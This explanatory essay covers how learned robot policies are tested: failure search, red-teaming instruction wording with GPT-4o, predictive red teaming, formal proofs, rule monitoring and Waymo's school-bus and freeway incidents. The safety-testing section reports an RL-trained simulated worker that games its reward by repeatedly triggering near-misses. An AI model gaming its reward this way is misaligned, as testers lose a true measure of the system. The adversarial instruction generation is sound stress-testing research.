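The makers should also expect trouble with new kinds of red object, though perhaps less than MESA found. MESA's robot arms had to connect an unfamiliar name with an unfamiliar thing, but a robot that has learned what "red" means doesn't need to know what a kettle is. Still, π0.5 did no better on RoboLab's colour tasks than on RoboLab's tasks as a whole, which gives some reason for caution.

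If the policy takes a written instruction, the makers can run another test with very little extra work. They can leave every scene as it is and change the instruction from "stop before red objects" to "stop before green objects". A policy that uses the instruction should now drive past or around the red box and stop for the green one. If it still stops for the red box, the word "red" in the original instruction probably had little to do with its earlier success.

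## Searching for failures instead of sampling cases

In the tests described so far, testers choose all the cases before the first run, either by plan or at random. In a search, they use the result of each run to choose the next case. A search only has to find a case in which the robot fails, whereas a sampled suite estimates how often it fails, so the suite's cases must resemble real use or have known weights.

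The difference between searching and sampling matters most when failures are rare. If the stopping robot misses one red object in 10,000, 300 random runs have only a 3% chance of including a miss. A search can have a much better chance of finding one if the successful runs show which changes to the test make a miss more likely.

### A search loop for the stopping robot

The distance left when the robot comes to rest is one such clue. Under the hospital's rule it must be at least 0.3 metres, so a run that ends at 0.4 metres passes but is nearly a miss. In a simulator, a program can use this distance as follows:

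1. Propose a scene and run the policy in it.
2. Record the gap between the robot and the red object.
3. Change one thing in the scene and run the policy again.
4. Keep the change if the gap shrank, and undo it otherwise.
5. Repeat until the gap is below 0.3 metres or the budget runs out.

A short search might go like this:

| Run | Scene | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red cushion, sun 40° above the horizon | 0.90 m | starting point |
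| 2 | Sun at 20° | 0.70 m | keep |
| 3 | Sun at 20°, larger cushion | 0.75 m | undo |
| 4 | Sun at 10° | 0.45 m | keep |
| 5 | Sun at 10°, half the cushion hidden | 0.10 m | miss |

The loop can get stuck. If the robot's real weakness is kettles under the red exit lamp, small changes to a scene with a cushion in sunlight may never reveal it, so testers should restart from many different scenes. The loop also tends to produce impossible scenes, because the easiest way to shrink the gap is to drop the cushion half a metre in front of a fast robot. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors* (2025) describes AIProbe, a tool that handles this by giving the same task to a planning program. If the planner can complete the task safely and the agent can't, the agent is probably at fault. If no safe plan exists, the scene is unsuitable.

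The problem is harder if the robot stops at a comfortable 0.9 metres in every scene except the few where it doesn't brake at all, because the gap in the other scenes doesn't help predict those failures.

### Learning from weaker versions

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind studied this all-or-nothing kind of failure in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018). Their simulated agents either drove a racing car, and failed if it hit a wall, or kept a humanoid body standing, and failed if it fell. After 300,000 training episodes, a typical humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Even 300,000 random test episodes would have had a 7% chance of showing no falls.

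Versions of the same agents saved earlier in training failed far more often. Uesato and colleagues used those failures to train a network that predicts, from the shape of the track or the body's starting pose, how likely the agent is to fail. They then drew many random starting conditions, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. The table gives the expected number of episodes to find one failure, for the median of five agents of each type.

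| Agent | Random testing | Search with the predictor | Median reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198-fold |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100-fold |

For the humanoid, the expected time to find a failure fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. A simpler method, rerunning the starting conditions that had caused failures in training, took a median of 10,000 episodes. It found no failures for one humanoid agent that still failed from other starting conditions, which is a reason not to rely on regression tests alone.

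The method assumes that the finished agent fails in ways related to its earlier versions. If the stopping robot's last round of training introduced a new fault, such as ignoring red things on carpet, a predictor built from older versions could steer the search away from it.

Uesato and colleagues also turned their search into an estimate of the failure rate. If the search picks a starting condition x with probability q(x), and x normally comes up with probability p(x), the estimate is

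(1/n) Σᵢ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] cᵢ

where cᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. For example, if the search shows the stopping robot low sun 20 times as often as real use does, each miss in low sun counts as a twentieth of a miss. To get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence, the driving agent needed 750 episodes instead of 11,000, and the humanoid 15,000 instead of 510,000. But if the predictor wrongly rates a dangerous scene as safe, the search rarely goes there and the estimate will usually be too low. Running ordinary random tests alongside guards against this and at most doubles the cost.

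### Failures in simple mazes

Agents can fail in easy scenes as well as difficult ones. In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues tested agents that navigated computer-generated 3D mazes from a first-person view. The agents did as well as people on average, but when the researchers searched over wall layouts, they found surprisingly simple mazes in which the agents never reached the goal. When one agent failed in a maze, others often did too, even those with quite different networks.

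Kohli and colleagues add that random sampling almost never produced such mazes, and that the agents still usually failed after the researchers had removed many of the walls. Simplifying failure cases in this way is useful after any search. If the stopping robot hits a half-hidden cushion in low sun beside two trolleys, the testers can take away the trolleys, then uncover the cushion, and keep only the conditions needed to reproduce the failure. The simpler test makes the cause easier to identify.

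### Rewording the instruction

Red teaming means looking for a system's weak points as an opponent would. In *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024) applied it to the wording of ordinary instructions for simulated robot arms. They gave the AI model GPT-4o an image of the scene and a brief name for the task, and asked it for challenging instructions. They ran the robot on each instruction, included the ones it failed as examples in the next request, and repeated the process.

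| Policy and tasks | Original instructions | Generated instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 3D-Diffuser, 27 tasks in CALVIN | about 90% | 53% |
| 3D-Diffuser, 18 tasks in RLBench | 79% | 3% |
| OpenVLA, picking up a drink can | 76% | 31% |

For the last two rows, Karnik and colleagues didn't use any feedback from failures because the model's first list was hard enough. Those rows therefore show how sensitive the policies were to new wording more than how well the search works. On CALVIN, the feedback did lower success further. Instructions refined against 3D-Diffuser also lowered the success of another policy, GR-1, which suggests that the two share some weaknesses.

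Some of the failures may come from faulty tests. For the task of pushing something into a drawer, one of the hardest instructions was only to identify the drawer and open it fully, so a robot that did exactly that would have failed. "Pull it towards yourself", another instruction with no successes, is clear to a person standing at the drawer but less clear for an arm bolted to a table. A search tends to find faulty tests along with real failures, because both lower the score, so a person should read the worst cases before anyone retrains the robot on them.

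### Predicting failures from edited photographs

Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, tried to find out which changes of scene would hurt a real robot arm without running it in those scenes. Their method, RoboART, has four steps:

1. Take pictures from the start of ordinary runs and have an image editor change one factor, for example by adding a person beside the table.
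2. Have a second model choose the best of four edits, or discard them all if none shows the change correctly.
3. Feed each edited picture to the policy and measure how far its internal representation lies from those of similar ordinary pictures.
4. Count the picture as unfamiliar if the distance exceeds a threshold. The predicted success rate is the share of pictures that don't exceed it.

They set the threshold so that the prediction is right under ordinary conditions. Both policies they tested succeeded in about 65% of ordinary trials, so the threshold had to classify about 35% of ordinary pictures as unfamiliar.

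Majumdar and colleagues then checked RoboART's predictions in more than 500 real trials, covering twelve changes of lighting, background, nearby objects and table height. For one policy, raising or lowering the table by a few centimetres cut success from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close by made hardly any difference. RoboART correctly predicted that the table change would do much more harm. Its predictions were off by an average of 10 percentage points for this policy and 19 for the other. Majumdar and colleagues describe errors of this size as roughly the noise to expect from 20 trials per condition. Chance alone would produce an average difference of at most about 9 points, so their description is fair for the first policy but generous for the second.

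Majumdar and colleagues also used the predictions to guide retraining. They recorded about 100 new demonstrations under each of the three conditions with the worst predicted performance (blue light, a blue background and a changed table height). Success rose two- to sevenfold under those conditions and two- to fivefold under other colours of light and background. They did not compare this with retraining on the same amount of data from randomly chosen conditions, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from using the predictions to choose.

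The makers of the stopping robot could use this method to decide which corridors to visit first. They would still have to choose the changes themselves, and the method misses anything a picture doesn't show, such as a heavier parcel that lengthens the braking distance. Editing the lighting also leaves the old shadows in place. A bigger problem for this robot is that the method measures unfamiliarity, and a policy that relies on a proxy cue can fail in scenes similar to its training data. If the robot stops for everything at the fire door, the network may represent a green ball there much like the red balls in training. The method would then predict success, but the robot would stop when it shouldn't.

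### When the tester exploits its own reward

Testers can also train the opponent by reinforcement learning, but the reward they write for it can go wrong in the same way as a robot's reward. In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023) tested a simulated factory robot that carries parts among workers. The robot used a hand-designed controller, with a laser scanner as a backup in most tests. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a simulated worker to walk in ways that made the robot hit it. They didn't count collisions in which the worker walked into a stationary robot, or into a moving one from behind.

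The worker earned between 100 and 200 points for a collision. To guide it towards one, Huck and colleagues also gave it e^(−d) points at every time step while the robot was moving, where d is its distance from the robot in metres. At half a metre, that is 0.61 points per step, so about 165 steps earn as much as the mildest collision, if later points count as much as earlier ones. The worker learned to collect points for near-misses instead of causing a collision. It stepped in front of the robot, triggered an emergency stop, stepped back so that the robot started again, and repeated this until time ran out.

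When Huck and colleagues rewarded only the highest risk reached in each run, they saw no more of this behaviour, and computing time fell by 19% to 61%. In 24 of 27 comparisons, the worker trained with the new reward found more collisions than one that walked at random.

The collisions were not much more varied, though. Huck and colleagues sorted them by features such as direction and speed, which gave eight or nine possible types in each of nine set-ups. Across all nine, random walking found 59 of 78 types and the trained worker found 62, so training had mostly produced more collisions of the same types. Repeated collisions help confirm a fault, but a maker who saw thousands of them might easily overestimate how many different faults the search had explored.

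Repetition is what one should expect from a search whose only goal is failure. Uesato and colleagues point out that if the tester knew every scene's failure probability, the quickest way to get one failure would be to run the single most dangerous scene again and again. To find other faults, testers have to reward variety. Karnik and colleagues choose instructions c₁ to c_N to minimise

Σᵢ R(π, cᵢ) − Div(c₁, …, c_N)

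where R is the success of policy π on an instruction and Div measures how much the instructions differ. In practice, they generate five lists each time and keep the most varied one.

For the stopping robot, the search could score each scene by how far the gap falls short of 0.3 metres, plus a bonus of 0.1 for each factor that differs from the nearest failure already found. If the robot touches the same red cushion in low sun again, the score is 0.3. If it stops 0.2 metres from a kettle under the exit lamp, in a scene that differs in four factors, the score is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. The search therefore moves on to kettles. If the bonus is too large, the search will collect unusual scenes in which the robot stops correctly.

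### What a proof can cover

If a search finds no failures, a better search might still find one. Formal verification aims to settle this by proving a statement about every case in a defined set. Kohli and colleagues describe a method that works with ranges instead of single numbers. If each pixel may vary a little, the method calculates the range of values that each layer of the network can produce, ending with the output.

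A toy network shows how this works. Let r and g be the red and green values of a picture, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let the robot brake if its output exceeds 0.2:

- a = max(0, r − g)
- b = max(0, r + g − 0.9)
- output = a − b

Suppose a picture has r = 0.8 and g = 0.2, and each may change by up to 0.05. Then a lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and b between 0 and 0.2, so the output lies between 0.3 and 0.7. It always exceeds 0.2, which proves that the robot brakes for all of these infinitely many pictures.

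The method can also fail to prove something true. If the robot braked only above 0.35, the range from 0.3 to 0.7 would not prove that it always brakes, even though the output here equals 0.9 − 2g and never falls below 0.4. The range is too wide because the method treats a and b as if they could vary independently. In a deep network, this error grows from layer to layer, and much of the research aims to reduce it.

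A proof of this kind is useful because slight changes to a picture can cause errors, such as a classifier labelling a school bus an ostrich. But the proof covers only small changes to one picture, and viewing the same box from a metre to the left changes the picture too much for the proof to apply.

To prove something about a whole drive, the makers also need a mathematical model of how the robot moves and what its camera sees. They can then calculate every state the robot could reach and check that none of them breaks the rule. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2025), a survey of this work, reports that these calculations have mostly worked only in small simulated cases, such as quadrotors and simplified cars. Many of the tools handle only fairly small networks of a simple type. Researchers have begun to extend them to transformers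 and diffusion models, the designs behind most current robot policies, but the tools still can't handle most of these networks.

A proof about the network requires a formula that picks out exactly the pictures in which a red object is in the way, and larger computers wouldn't solve the problem of writing one. The colours in the picture aren't enough, because of cases like the red box at dusk and the white wall under the exit lamp. Anyone who could write the formula would already have a perfect detector and wouldn't need to train one. The makers could instead define red by measuring the object's surface, but they would then need an exact model of how light and the camera turn that surface into pixels, and the proof would be only as reliable as that model.

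They can still prove something useful about the brakes. With the delay and braking power assumed earlier, let v be the speed in metres per second, d the distance to the object in metres, and

B = v²/2 + 0.2v + 0.3 − d

If the robot gives the braking command before B rises above zero, it will stop at least 0.3 metres from a stationary object ahead. At 1 metre per second, this gives the same 1 metre as before. The proof holds for every speed and every kind of object, as long as something reports the object in time. Tests are still needed to find out whether the learned policy does so.

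### Checking recorded runs against rules

Formal rules are also useful without a proof, because a computer can check recorded runs against them. Signal temporal logic is a language for such rules. In it, G means "at all times" and F[0,2] means "at some time within the next two seconds". For the stopping robot, a tester could write

G(red → d ≥ 0.3)
G((red and d < 1) → F[0,2](v < 0.01))

"Red" means that a red object is in the robot's path, which the testers know because they put it there. The first rule requires the robot to keep its distance, and the second requires it to stop. Besides a verdict, the logic gives each run a number for the margin by which it kept or broke a rule. For the first rule, this is the smallest value of d − 0.3 while a red object is in the path. A run whose smallest gap is 0.5 metres scores 0.2, and one whose smallest gap is 0.1 metres scores −0.2. The search loop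 can use this number directly, and specialists call such a search falsification.

In *ROVER*, Sakano, An and colleagues imagine a regulator who can watch a robot but not look inside it. They recorded runs of two learned policies, one for a racing game and one for a small wheeled robot in simulation, and checked the runs against six rules. They then used the results to change the rewards, retrained the policies and checked them again.

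| Rule | Runs that kept it before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Racing: stay under the speed limit | 30% | 83% |
| Racing: return to the track within 60 steps | 8% | 99% |
| Racing: don't accelerate until a sharp turn is over | 87% | 95% |
| Wheeled robot: end sharp turns within 50 steps | 9% | 36% |
| Wheeled robot: reach the goal within 800 steps | 18% | 54% |
| Wheeled robot: leave an obstacle's vicinity within 50 steps | 45% | 67% |

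Compliance rose by an average of 39.5 percentage points. Some of the gain for the wheeled robot may reflect more training, since the first version was deliberately undertrained. After retraining, 99% of runs followed the rule about returning to the track, but judging by the scores, the worst violation was exactly as severe as before.

Sakano and colleagues say their method doesn't address coverage or rare events, so testers still have to supply varied runs. A monitor can also apply the same rules to a robot at work and halt it when it breaks one, but the robot's own camera may then be the only way to detect a red object. If the camera-based policy fails to detect a red bag, a monitor that relies on the same perception probably will too.

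### What a clean result is worth

Suppose the makers try each method and none of them finds a miss.

| Method | What a clean result supports | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 300 randomly sampled runs | A miss rate under 1% in the sampled conditions | Rarer faults, and other conditions |
| Search | This search found no miss within its budget | Anything a better search would find |
| Proof | No violation anywhere in the defined set | The model, or the definition of the rule |
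| Rules checked on recorded runs | Those runs kept those rules | Every other run |

The best argument for sampling is that it estimates how often the robot will fail, which is usually what a buyer wants to know. Any complicated policy probably fails somewhere, so a single failure found by searching hardly distinguishes a good robot from a bad one. Search results can also make comparisons unfair. If the test's makers refine scenes to make one policy fail and then run a rival on the same scenes, the rival has an advantage.

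Search is more useful when a single miss could injure someone, or when people can repeat a failure once they discover it. If a search finds no failures, how much that proves depends on the quality of the search. Kohli and colleagues report that many image classifiers that looked robust against weak attacks got almost nothing right against stronger ones. The robot's makers can test their search by first running it on older versions with known faults, or on copies with deliberately added ones. A clean result on the new version is fairly reassuring, at least about faults of those kinds, if the search found 18 of 20 such faults, but it means very little if the search found only three.

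Of these methods, only a proof covers cases nobody has run, so the makers should use one wherever they can state the rule exactly. For this robot, that means the brakes and perhaps small changes to individual pictures. For the rest, they can search for failures during development, repair what they find, and then measure the miss rate on a sealed random sample. Scenes from the search shouldn't go into that sample unless each is properly weighted, because otherwise a more thorough search would make the same robot look worse.

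## What deployed robots and driverless cars show about tests passed earlier

Driverless cars are the closest large-scale counterpart to the stopping robot, because they have to stop for red lights, stop signs and school buses. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, has thousands of them on American roads. The cars passed Waymo's tests before it deployed them, and regulators, schools and other drivers have since recorded some of their mistakes.

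Waymo uses trained networks to recognise other road users and predict what they will do. It is less clear how much of the final driving decision also comes from training. Koopman, who has worked on the safety of such vehicles for some 30 years, calls the company cagey about this in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*. Before a release, Waymo runs new software in simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads with a specialist at the wheel, then installs it on the fleet in stages. It doesn't publish its full list of test cases, so outsiders can't tell which school bus scenes it includes.

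### Cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on

An American school bus flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign while children get on or off. Other drivers must stop and stay stopped. This rule is close to the robot's own, including how long a stop has to last.

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street. According to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a summary by NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, the car stopped at first. It then steered round the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and drove away along the other side of the bus. NHTSA opened an investigation in October based on a media report about this one incident. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought it very likely that there had been others.

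Waymo gave its explanation in December, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had a feature that keeps them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 the company released software that predicted other road users' intentions in a new way. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classed a waiting car as being in the school bus's way, and the car drove on to clear the path when it should have stayed stopped.

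The feature existed before the August release, but Waymo says the problem appeared only then. This is a good reason to rerun tests a system has already passed after changing any part of it, even a part unrelated to stopping.

Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October while investigating a rise in such events. The company installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

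This may not be the whole explanation. Koopman objects that in many of the videos the cars don't visibly stop or even slow down, which doesn't fit the account of cars waiting and then moving off. The Austin school district's transport director makes much the same point in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. TechCrunch's *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin* reports that Waymo explained the Atlanta case differently, saying that the bus partly blocked a driveway and the car couldn't detect its signals. So there were probably at least two faults, one in what the cars detected and one in how they responded.

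### Violations after the fix

Austin's school district had documented 19 violations by 20 November, five of them after 5 November, when Waymo told the district that the update was in place. Those five are weak evidence against the fix, because Waymo was still installing it until 17 November and some of the cars may have had the old software. Later violations are stronger evidence. In early December the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses of different makes, and the company brought two cars for four hours of tests. Waymo said in a statement to FOX 7 Austin (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*) that it had collected data on various light patterns and conditions. The transport director said that two or three more violations followed the tests. By mid-January the district's total was 24.

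The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, describes one of these late cases. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus. Three other cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the cars: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car drove past before the assistant answered "No", and the Waymo car then passed the bus while its stop arms were still out.

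In November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. According to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents the agency identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The fix therefore didn't end the problem, but the larger number of later incidents doesn't show that it made the problem worse, because the period before the fix was much shorter than the period since.

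Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) found in the agency's filing that the full count is also confidential. At most ten of Austin's 24 violations came after 5 November, so Austin's figures alone don't produce a majority after the fix. The agency must have counted other incidents, from later months or other places.

Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026. Austin documented five violations in the eight weeks after 20 November, and even at that rate, a gap this long is unlikely to be chance. The software may have improved, the cars may have met fewer school buses, or the authorities may have issued fewer citations for the same behaviour. Calculating a miss rate requires the number of encounters, and in December 2025 NHTSA asked Waymo how often each of its vehicles had met a stopped school bus.

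### The same case on a coverage map

The two incidents that federal agencies described most fully differ in nearly every respect that a coverage map would record.

| Factor | Atlanta, September 2025 | Austin, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | From a side street on the bus's right | From the opposite direction |
| Signals | Red lights, stop arm and crossing arm | Red lights and two stop arms |
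| Children | Getting off | Getting on |
| First response | Stopped, then drove round the front | Stopped, then asked for help |
| Remote assistant | Not mentioned | Gave a wrong answer |
| Software | Before the fix | After the fix |

Conditions in Austin were ordinary, with a clear sky, a dry road and daylight. The unusual factors were the other drivers, who kept going, and the human assistant. A map for such a system needs at least three levels for the assistant's answer: right, wrong and missing. Someone also has to specify what the car should do if the answer contradicts what its cameras show.

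No regulator has said that Waymo's suite lacked scenes like these. The software may have passed tests with the same levels but failed on a combination of them or on something that neither account mentions.

By a rough calculation, a session like the one in the parking lot can cover very little. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) concerns buses that are preparing to load or unload, doing so, or finishing. Seven buses, four directions of approach and these three stages make 84 combinations. If each encounter took five minutes, two cars could manage 96 in four hours. That is enough to try each combination once, with only 12 encounters left for dusk, rain, passing traffic or mistaken assistants.

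### Closed freeways

Waymo's cars also had repeated trouble with roadworks. In May 2026 some of them drove into freeway construction zones, and the company suspended freeway rides. NHTSA recorded the defect as software that might let a car enter a closed zone and continue at speed. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles in June and later resumed freeway rides.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways on 11 November, and a department spokesperson told KQED that the cars were "an imminent hazard to public safety" (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo then paused freeway rides in every city where it had offered them. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From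 California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* quotes the company as saying that there were no injuries or collisions on Route 101. The department hasn't said when it might lift the ban.

In both the bus and roadworks cases, the company repaired a known fault, but similar failures happened again. This can happen when a repair works for the recorded cases but not for the whole pattern behind them, or when two different faults cause similar behavior.

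### Fewer injuries and repeated violations

Waymo also has a good overall safety record. By the company's figures, which Potter quotes, its cars have had 82% fewer injury crashes over their driverless miles than human-driven cars.

A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. If human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the same distance, Waymo would have had about 180. The margin of error on that count is about 26 either way, which would put the reduction between 79% and 85%. Waymo did the analysis itself, and the comparison depends on how well it matched the human drivers to its own roads and conditions.

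The low crash rate and the violations are compatible, mainly because they measure different things. A car that passes a school bus breaks the law and puts children at risk, but it seldom hits anyone, so the violation rarely adds to the number of injury crashes. The crash figure is also an average over all kinds of driving. Take the average human injury rate per mile as 1 and Waymo's as 0.18, and suppose there is some situation, making up 0.1% of its miles, in which its cars are twenty times as dangerous as the average human driver. The overall rate is then

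0.999 × 0.18 + 0.001 × 20 ≈ 0.20

The headline would change from 82% fewer injury crashes to 80% fewer, and nobody could find the dangerous situation by looking at it.

The miles also come from a series of software versions. Koopman points out that Waymo had driven most of its first 100 million miles on earlier versions. The August 2025 release introduced a fault that driving before then couldn't have revealed.

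People disagree about whether driverless cars should be judged by their overall safety record or by how they handle each situation. Waymo usually answers complaints about school buses with its overall record. Koopman wants a robotaxi to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in each specific situation, and to stay out of any situation where it isn't. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, and the company refused. If the 82% figure is right, a complete halt during those hours could cause more injuries than it prevented, because human drivers would replace the robotaxis. But Koopman also suggests narrower measures, such as avoiding scheduled bus stops at the scheduled times. These would barely reduce Waymo's driving, so its overall record is a poor reason to reject them.

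Koopman's comparison with human drivers is less convincing. He divides Austin's 24 violations by Waymo's roughly 200 cars there and gets 12%, compared with roughly 1% for the city's human drivers. But a robotaxi may drive all day and meet many more buses than a private car, so a fair comparison would divide violations by encounters with buses. His point about repetition is stronger. About 98% of the people who received a violation notice in Austin's first semester didn't get a second, whereas all of Waymo's cars can repeat the same mistake until the company changes the software.

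### What a fleet can and can't reveal

Driving on real roads shows testers how often each condition occurs, which they need to know to weight the failure rates in a coverage map. If Waymo counts its encounters with stopped buses, it can measure that bucket's share of real use instead of guessing. Real driving also produces cases that a designer might not write down, such as a car that waits correctly, detects other vehicles passing, sends a question to a person and receives the wrong answer.

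However, somebody has to notice the failures. Cameras on all 519 of Austin's buses recorded violations by Waymo's cars, along with some 7,000 a year by other vehicles. Los Angeles schools told Education Week (2026) that they had no documented incidents, which could mean that none happened or that nobody recorded them. The problem is worse for the stopping robot, because if it fails to detect a red bag, its own log will show an ordinary drive down an empty corridor. To catch such failures, the makers could put fixed cameras in a few corridors or ask the porters what they saw.

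Rare harms take too long to show up in crash statistics, as RAND's figure of 275 million miles without a death illustrates. A danger like the one involving the school buses would appear in those statistics only after a car had hit a child.

Recording a failure also doesn't establish its cause. A bus camera shows that a car drove past, but not whether the car failed to detect the stop arm, wrongly predicted what the bus would do or followed bad advice from a remote assistant. NHTSA therefore asked Waymo for video of each incident, the car's planned path, its predictions of how other road users would move and any exchange with a remote assistant.

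A fleet also cannot supply evidence about places it avoids. NHTSA reports that Waymo's software could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. While developing a fix, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. These changes protect passengers, but they also make a later record without flooding incidents weak evidence of how the cars handle floods. The same is true of freeways during the current pause.

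### Turning an incident into test cases

The recording of a failure is a good start for a test, but engineers can't simply play it back. Suppose the new software stops ten metres earlier than the old. In the recording, the car behind keeps to its old path and drives straight through the one that has stopped. The simulator therefore has to make other road users react. For the Austin case, the steps might be:

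1. Rebuild the street, the bus and the traffic from the recordings, and check that the old software fails there too.
2. Remove one element at a time, such as the passing cars or the assistant's answer, until the failure disappears.
3. Generate variants with other buses, streets, approaches and answers.
4. Give some variants to the developers and seal the rest, as with any failure that goes into training.
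5. Add matched cases where the car should drive on, such as a parked school bus with its signals off, to catch false stops.
6. Release the repaired version to a few cars and compare their failures per encounter with the old rate.

If the first step doesn't reproduce the failure, the simulator lacks something that mattered on the street, which is a reason to doubt its other results. Like scenes found by searching, the new cases also need weights before they are included in an overall failure rate, and here the weights come from the fleet's counts.

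### What regulators and standards ask for

The American automatic-braking standard specifies its test scenes in detail, but it covers only braking for vehicles and pedestrians. For the rest of a driverless car's behaviour, NHTSA has mostly acted after something has gone wrong. In its letter to Waymo, NHTSA asked for every test, simulation and analysis related to the school-bus incidents, along with the measures and criteria the company had used, but didn't set a number of cases or a pass rate. California's regulators want proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before the cars return to the freeways. The regulators haven't said publicly how many tests would be enough.

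International rules go further towards varied tests. UN Regulation 157, for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, describes test scenarios such as another vehicle cutting in. The testing body, not the manufacturer, chooses the combinations of speed, target and road curvature. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when no part has broken, which fits the school-bus case well. Under this standard, developers sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, then work to reduce the hazardous ones, including those nobody has yet identified. Under UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, developers present a structured argument that the product is safe, with evidence for each step, but largely choose their own tests.

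### Homes and hospitals

The factors to test are fairly easy to list for roads. Governments standardise the colours of lights and signs, lanes have known widths, and a company can map every street it serves. After the flooding fault, Waymo could change the maps for its whole fleet at once. Yet its cars still passed stopped school buses, which are among the most standardised objects on the road.

No authority decides what a red object in a hospital looks like. Staff move beds and trolleys every hour, visitors bring balloons, and a ward may change its curtains without telling the robot's makers. Homes vary even more, and a map of one is of little use in another. Homes are also private, so nobody puts cameras on the red objects in a kitchen, and no school district or police force counts how often a robot drives into one. The makers would depend on owners to report failures, and many owners would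 probably pick up whatever the robot knocked over without reporting it.
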